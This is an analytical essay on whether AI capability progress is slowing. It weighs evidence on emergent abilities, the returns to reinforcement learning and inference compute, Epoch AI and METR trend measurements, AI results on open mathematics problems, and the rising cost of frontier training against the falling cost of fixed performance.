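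In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent sudden jumps in ability came mostly from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. As accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With enough test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

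*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives a good example from newer models. Final scores stayed near zero until about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then rose sharply, but results from smaller models accurately predicted larger models' performance on every intermediate step.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted that some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two exams began to rise sharply once the loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that chance also plays a part. With the same data and settings, some random starting points led to steady improvement with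 scale and others to a jump.

All-or-nothing scores can mislead anyone judging whether progress is slowing. A score can stay near zero while a model steadily improves, and a sudden rise doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying progress has sped up.

### Why longer tasks are not guaranteed

Under the formula, a small fall in the error rate brings a large gain in ability only if the rate keeps falling towards zero. It might level off, as the loss does, for instance because some instructions are ambiguous or some tools give wrong results. The table compares two invented series of models. In one, each generation halves the error rate. In the other, 0.4% of steps always go wrong, and each generation halves only the remaining errors.

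| Generation | Error rate, no floor | Steps at even odds | Error rate, 0.4% floor | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 138 | 0.7% | 99 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 277 | 0.55% | 126 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 554 | 0.475% | 146 |

With a floor, the gains shrink from 30 steps to 27 and then 20, when they would otherwise grow with each generation. No later generation can get past 173 steps unless it can also repair mistakes. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their running sum is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

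## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have better returns than pretraining?

In the experiments by Sinha's team, models could add up far longer lists of numbers when they reasoned in writing first. Developers started spending heavily on this kind of improvement in late 2024. That September, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with charts showing that scores rose with two inputs besides pretraining: the compute used for reinforcement learning and the inference compute used for each answer.

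Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both seem to need a larger multiple of compute than pretraining for the same gain, and reinforcement learning needs by far the largest. At first, the gains still took little additional compute because developers had used so little on these methods before.

### How the two inputs raise scores

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program scores them, often with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

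Inference compute helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and build on earlier results. It can also make several attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a right answer. Two attempts then succeed 36% of the time, four 59%, eight 83% and sixteen 97%. The second attempt adds 16 percentage points and the sixteenth adds less than one. Without a reliable checker the gains are smaller, since the model may pick a wrong answer even when one of its attempts is right.

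### One bit for a whole attempt

Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so each token adds less.

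A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information for the entire attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two, in which case the reward would provide 3 million times less information per token than pretraining.

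Even one bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%. The model therefore learns very little from problems that are far too hard for it or that it nearly always solves, which makes it harder for a developer to reach 99.9% reliability.

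These figures are limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn, and Ord notes that much of the information in pretraining is of little value to anyone, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. It says that imitation supplies about as much information per token as pretraining but works less well than reinforcement learning, because most of the information in text is unrelated to whether the task succeeds, while the single bit from the reward indicates exactly that. The essay gives no measurements, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat bits per token as a measure of returns.

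The same essay acknowledges that a model can't learn much from reinforcement learning unless it already succeeds sometimes after pretraining. For harder tasks, developers therefore add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the behaviour they want.

### What Ord reads off OpenAI's charts

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), tried to estimate the returns themselves. The two charts from o1's launch plot accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the spacing suggested that each covered about a 100-fold increase. A labelled version, which Ord reproduces in a preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, confirms this.

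On the inference chart, 100 times the compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%. On the reinforcement learning chart, it raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so the climb from 20% to 80% should take twice as many tenfold increases, four instead of two. That is where the figure of 10,000 comes from. A chart for o3, the next model, covers a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning and goes from about 26% to 88%. (Taken literally, these readings imply a factor of 4,000 to 7,000 for the 60 points, so 10,000 is a round number.)

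OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 are consistent with this rule. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which under the rule should be worth about three times as much inference, and o1 does need about three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord finds the same gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which he infers from the pattern.

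To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, he uses two earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. He then doubles the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, so a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. This comparison is the shakiest step, partly because one of the two estimates comes from programs that play board games.

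### Why it was cheap at first

Poor returns on each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning matter little while the increases use almost no compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The table extends Ord's illustrative figures for o1 and o3, with pretraining compute set to 1. He estimates that each new row brings the same gain as letting the model reason for three times as long.

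| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the cost of training, while the last multiplies it by nine. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, although the chart had no numbers. Ord thought that the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected one more jump from scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold (in the preprint, perhaps two from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase), and then no more cheap gains. A millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size.

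How long reinforcement learning remains a bargain also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer spends R on reinforcement learning and D on running the model over its lifetime. Tripling the length of every answer costs an extra 2D, while doing ten times as much reinforcement learning costs an extra 9R. If both bring the same gain, the training is cheaper as long as R is below about 22% of D. In the third row, where reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the developer should prefer more training if running the model costs more than four and a half times as much as pretraining it. A model with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably cost that much to run, but the developer would still have to pay for the training up front.

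### What the charts leave out

The training curves come from one company and one kind of maths exam, and the newest model in the analysis is GPT-5, from August 2025. Exam scores also flatten near the top, as MMLU-Pro scores do, so the straight lines are probably the middle of an S-curve. They show how fast scores rose in that stretch, but not where the scores would have stopped rising.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?* thought its argument missed the main reason for reinforcement learning. If 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning is worth 100 times as much inference, then the version of Grok 4 from before that training, given 100 times as long to think, should match the finished model. The commenter doubted that it would, because more thinking helps any model only up to a limit, and reinforcement learning seems to raise that limit.

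Ord largely agreed. He had compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the older model it was probably built on. At equal length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. Customers then have to pay for those longer chains on every use, he argued, and someone who pays a dollar a day for a chatbot won't pay a thousand for a better one. The commenter replied that a model that can finish longer tasks is worth much more to its users. I doubt either is right for every customer. The commenter's view seems more plausible for a software company than for somebody who wants help with recipes.

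Another commenter corrected the link between the two essays. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient at every stage, its line on a logarithmic chart would move sideways but keep the same slope. A flatter slope requires the inefficiency to get worse as training goes on, which longer attempts could cause. While DeepSeek was training R1, the average attempt grew roughly in step with the number of training rounds, from 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute per round grows in proportion to the number of rounds already completed, total compute grows with the square of the number of rounds, so 100 times the compute allows ten times the rounds. If scores rise by the same amount for each tenfold increase in rounds, this halves the slope.

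Ord accepted the correction and agreed that attempt length might account for much of the effect. The commenter expected returns to improve as companies spent more on good training problems as well as on compute. He guessed that matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is still a poor return but far less than a million times as much.

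In February 2026, a commenter called Peter raised a different problem under the copy Ord posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Developers can let a model think for a long time, keep the correct answers, and train the next model on them. The next model may then get the same results with less thinking, so the extra computation need not be permanent. Peter also objected that public comparisons between models mix up changes in pretraining, later training and test settings. This objection weakens the comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 more than it weakens the training curves.

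### A ceiling that developers can raise

Khatri and colleagues could avoid most of these problems because they ran the training themselves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems, held back 1,000 of them, and regularly measured how often the model solved those. The results fit an S-curve:

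R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement learning compute.
- R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

In the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. In a set of smaller runs, B was about 2 for their best method, which means a model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with four times the compute and reaches 99% by ten times C_mid. B would have to be about 0.3 for OpenAI's curve to take 10,000 times the compute over a similar stretch. The comparison is loose, but a likely reason for the difference is that Khatri's team kept training the same model on the same problems, and it soon learned most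 of what it could from them. OpenAI may have added harder problems along the way.

The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the method. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Larger batches of problems had the same effect, so a short test could easily have favoured the worse choice. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or keep the chips from sitting idle, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

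This division isn't clean, because most of the ceilings hardly moved when the team combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time. For example, the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the method was good, although it still helped a larger one.

A larger model beat the smaller one's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore depend partly on the pretrained model, so it is misleading to treat the two kinds of training as rivals. A developer whose model is close to its ceiling gets almost nothing from more reinforcement learning, but a better pretrained model could make it worthwhile again.

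Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article about the study, argues that such curves are more useful for choosing between methods than for revealing anything as fundamental as the pretraining laws. It also points out that the study didn't vary the training problems or determine which pretrained model would be the best starting point for a given budget. Both factors would matter a great deal for a forecast.

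### Larger reasoning models

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) measures what size adds once a model can reason. The researchers tested five DeepSeek models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, each of which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and finding an item in a list.

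Success fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer, much as the formula for compounding errors predicts. For addition, the length scale of this decline was 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. The length scale grew as the 0.69th power of model size, so doubling the parameters made it about 1.6 times longer. These returns diminish, but not severely. By comparison, the part of the loss that depends on model size in the refitted Chinchilla law shrinks only as the 0.35th power of model size.

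The larger models did not need fewer tokens. Since each token takes more compute to produce with a larger model, a correct answer to the same problem also takes more compute. But the tasks are simple, and the models are small by current standards. The study also does not directly measure the returns to more reinforcement learning, because it varied only model size.

### Do the gains spread?

Pretraining covers nearly every subject that people write about, so improving it tends to make a model better at many tasks that nobody specifically targeted. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suspects that reinforcement learning loses much of this breadth. He recalls that DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at individual Atari games, but that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*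 reaches a similar view. It theorizes that rewards carry few bits of information but that those bits are highly relevant to the rewarded task, so training improves that task dramatically and leaves most others about the same or slightly worse.

The experiments by Khatri and colleagues don't settle whether training a model on some subjects improves it at others. After training on maths, their model improved on AIME, which it hadn't trained on, but AIME is also a maths exam. When they trained on maths and code together, the model improved predictably at both, which shows that one model can learn two subjects at once without showing that either helps with a third.

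Developers can respond by building checkable tasks for more kinds of work. One LessWrong commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* expects a growing collection of such tasks to take up most training compute, even if reinforcement learning scales badly, because some skills are hard to learn from existing text. But if gains on one skill don't carry over to others, developers have to pay for each new skill separately. A program can check a proof or run code in seconds, but it can't easily assess whether a negotiation went well or a business plan was sound.

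## Has the measured progress of the best models slowed?

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* summarised the coverage that month. According to Reuters, the companies had nearly run out of human-written text, were paying more for disappointing results and had lost training time to energy shortages. Tech Brew wrote that some of the progress in language models might slow in the coming months, and that technology shares might adjust.

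In the same article, Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, said that performance from pretraining was levelling off but that the training that follows it still had plenty of room for improvement.

Her version has held up much better. OpenAI released the model in those stories, code-named Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and soon withdrew it. But by then developers were using more reinforcement learning and having models reason for longer, and the best models had begun to improve faster on most measures.

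### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index that combines several maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and acceleration means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

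Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest is a straight line, which represents constant progress. The second fits one line to reasoning models and another to all other models, and the third is a line that can bend once. The other five curve upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

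A flexible curve can fit almost any set of past scores, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were for later models. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of small releases can look like faster progress, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

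The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate because several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

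Only two of the eight options could have shown a slowdown, because Epoch AI did not allow the five curved ones to bend downwards. The test was therefore better at distinguishing acceleration from steady progress than at detecting a mild slowdown.

Epoch AI also can't say exactly what caused the change. Written reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. Whichever mattered most, the timing fits the previous section's account, in which methods brought large gains while developers were still spending little on them.

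On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best, so there was no sign of acceleration. There are two possible reasons. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the first reason is right, the speed-up doesn't even extend to all programming.

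Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, also concluded in 2026 that capability was not plateauing.

### The scores in November 2026

The best models' scores don't yet show a slowdown, though Toby Ord had expected the easy gains from reinforcement learning to run out after perhaps one or two more jumps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so scores rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, compared with about 18 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5.

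Fable 5.2 is also above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about AI's contributions to AI research. These contributions might be speeding up progress, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is only one data point.

One model's results are not enough to show that the whole field has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Claude Mythos, in the spring, looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. Outside estimates put it on the ordinary trend of Epoch AI's version. A commenter explained that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, but the outside version converted them to allow comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos could therefore be a leap for Anthropic without being one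 for the field, especially since Anthropic had been behind on the index. Todd also favoured the explanation that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, because it cost about five times as much to use.

Time horizons give a longer record. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought models might reach eight-hour horizons by August 2025 if reinforcement learning scaled up well. They didn't, and he saw no very large jumps, but horizons were doubling faster than before. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found an even faster pace.

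| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

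### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates, which works well when there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. METR (2026) explained in March that the older set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Fitting a different reasonable curve could lower a recent model's 50% horizon by up to 35%, or double its 80% horizon.

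How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Getting better data would take a lot of skilled work, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

The same problem has made forecasting difficult. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.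 METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her original forecast, but the tasks had changed, so this doesn't show that she was wrong to raise it.

Cotra also doubts that task length remains a meaningful measure beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a team can break a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can handle 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size. She doesn't expect this to work fully, because the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole. A commenter on Todd's post similarly argued that a junior programmer who can complete a task of several weeks isn't necessarily ready to plan a huge system.

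The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the recorded times people took to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task really took people twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The main risk is an error that varies with task length. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be relatively short, and the true growth would probably be faster than measured.

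Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the easier stretch can't explain why their horizons have grown faster since then, and it makes that growth more impressive.

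### Problems with no maximum score

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties because they have no top score, and nobody designed them to distinguish between this year's models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that people were mocking the best models a few years ago because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In the middle of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the best school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

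To see whether such cases were typical, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can disprove a general claim with a single example, made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's success on these problems therefore did not come mainly from finding counterexamples.

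Models are not about to run out of unsolved math problems either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 372 results that OpenAI released in October after giving a model about 4,000 major problems. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% proved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. A model that could solve half of the 4,000 would be far better than this one, and the test could still measure that improvement.

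The mathematics results are strong evidence against a plateau but weaker evidence of acceleration. As with other all-or-nothing scores, models that improved steadily could solve almost none of these problems for years and then dozens within months. The count also depends on how much computing and attention companies devote to mathematics, and both rose in 2026.

### Does "faster" mean anything?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is speeding up or slowing down, because no scale of AI capability has units of a fixed size. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. In contrast, a student who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be silly to call the first student 50% better.

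Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best time horizon in four successive years is 1, 4, 12 and 30 hours. The yearly gains rise from 3 to 8 to 18 hours, but the number of doublings per year falls from 2 to 1.6 to 1.3.

Treating hours as units of capability can give odd results, as Lewis shows. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. By that measure, the 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, although the two models came out less than three months apart. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, exponential growth in time horizons could reflect fairly steady growth in ability. On METR's older task set, the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage point increase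 in tasks completed.

The ECI has a similar problem. It is based on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as models improve, which determines how much improvement a point represents. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as twice as large as a rise from 27% to 50%. A nearly straight line fits the data about as well but would give somewhat different gaps between models.

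Lewis is more worried about the choice of benchmarks. In 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks that focused on maths, programming and multi-step problems. On average, these separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times more sharply than older benchmarks. The index may therefore have given more weight to the tasks that the new models did best.

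He suspects a similar fault in METR's data. The easiest quarter of the older task set consists mostly of very short software actions, and the rest is mostly longer tasks. Because errors compound over a long task, progress would seem to speed up when the best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which happened at about the time of the apparent acceleration. If he is right, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon isn't independent evidence of an acceleration, because reasoning models began to be scored on reasoning tests in both measures at the same time. WeirdML, a single test with no such switch between kinds of task, showed no acceleration.

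Lewis's explanation is clever but, as he admits, far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, and the ECI could have allowed for that correctly. His explanation also works better for 2024 than for what came later. By August 2025 the best models were well past the short tasks, yet the doubling time has since fallen again, from 135 days to about 110. METR's newer tasks may have created another join, but that would need evidence.

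Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a gentle upward curve into a straight line or even a downward curve, but it can't remove a sudden change of slope unless the stretching also changes abruptly at that point. Epoch AI's finding of a break between two lines is therefore harder to dismiss than any claim about whether progress is exponential. The general argument about scales can't explain the break, so Lewis looks for a specific flaw at that point.

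### Claims that survive

Lewis accepts that tests usually put models in roughly the right order. If the top scores on many different tests keep rising, the best models are still improving. The sizes of the gaps between models are less certain, although people can sometimes tell that one gap is much larger than another.

Claims about specific tasks can also be checked without settling how to measure intelligence. Examples are whether Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once and whether the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. A forecast can also be fairly tested in the unit it was stated in. Anyone who predicted in November 2024 that time horizons would double more slowly was wrong, regardless of how time horizons relate to intelligence.

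Reasoning models' scores improve two to three times as fast in Epoch AI's study, but their intelligence and usefulness may not be increasing at that rate.

For a general measure of progress, Lewis prefers money, because how much customers will pay for a better model at least shows what it is worth to them. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and became a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so we can't tell from revenue alone how much the models have improved.

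### Work that a program can't check

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. A program can check the answers to the tasks used for the chart, and to most of the tasks used for Epoch AI's three accelerating measures. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at the work that tests measure best.

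METR's November report includes some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same summary reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers finding none of the evaluations useful, but models could have improved over the year without yet designing a useful one.

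Epoch AI found a similar shortfall with tasks from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons he estimated from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam addresses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Employees' knowledge of the job may also explain part of the gap. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers completed tasks from maintaining METR's code about ten times faster than the people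 it recruited to time them. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore count as 12 minutes of work for an employee.

The gap can be large even if progress hasn't slowed. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter but doubled just as quickly, they would reach any given length about a year and a half later. The gap matters much more if it is growing, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the METR-based forecasts between June and October 2026. This difference could easily be temporary, since it comes from four months of data from one company. Better evidence may take a while. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

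## What does each further gain cost, and how long can spending grow?

Reaching a score that only the best AI models could achieve a year or two ago now costs a small fraction of what it did then, but each new record costs more than the last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two trends, and METR (2026) quotes its conclusion in a note on ways to measure ability that separates the two costs.

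The rising price matters more for whether progress slows, because a developer trying to build the most capable model has to pay it. A hospital that wants to summarise its records cares mostly about the falling price.

### Each new record costs more

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, cites a narrower projection of $1 billion to $3 billion for the best models of late 2027. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, compared with 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

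If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a run that cost $500 million at the start of 2026 would cost about $6 billion two years later and $75 billion after four. The projection for late 2027 is well below what this growth rate implies, so it may be based on slower growth, but estimates of current costs are too rough to confirm this.

The final training run is only part of what developers spend. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Josh You estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A $500 million training run would be about a twentieth of that quarter's spending. The rest covers experiments, other models and answering customers' requests. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that the more customers an AI company wins, the more compute it has to buy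 to serve them, often before it knows how many there will be.

### A given score gets cheaper

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over three years. The benchmarks cover maths, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter, which compounds to roughly a 13-fold fall in a year.

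*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold fall. This is an extreme case, since a cost that falls 13-fold a year would fall less than 50-fold in that time.

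How fast costs fall also depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. When models first reach a given score, the cost of achieving it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

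Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the best models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores and finds a much slower fall. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Without the adjustment, using the method that statistical agencies apply to software, they fell by only about a tenth.

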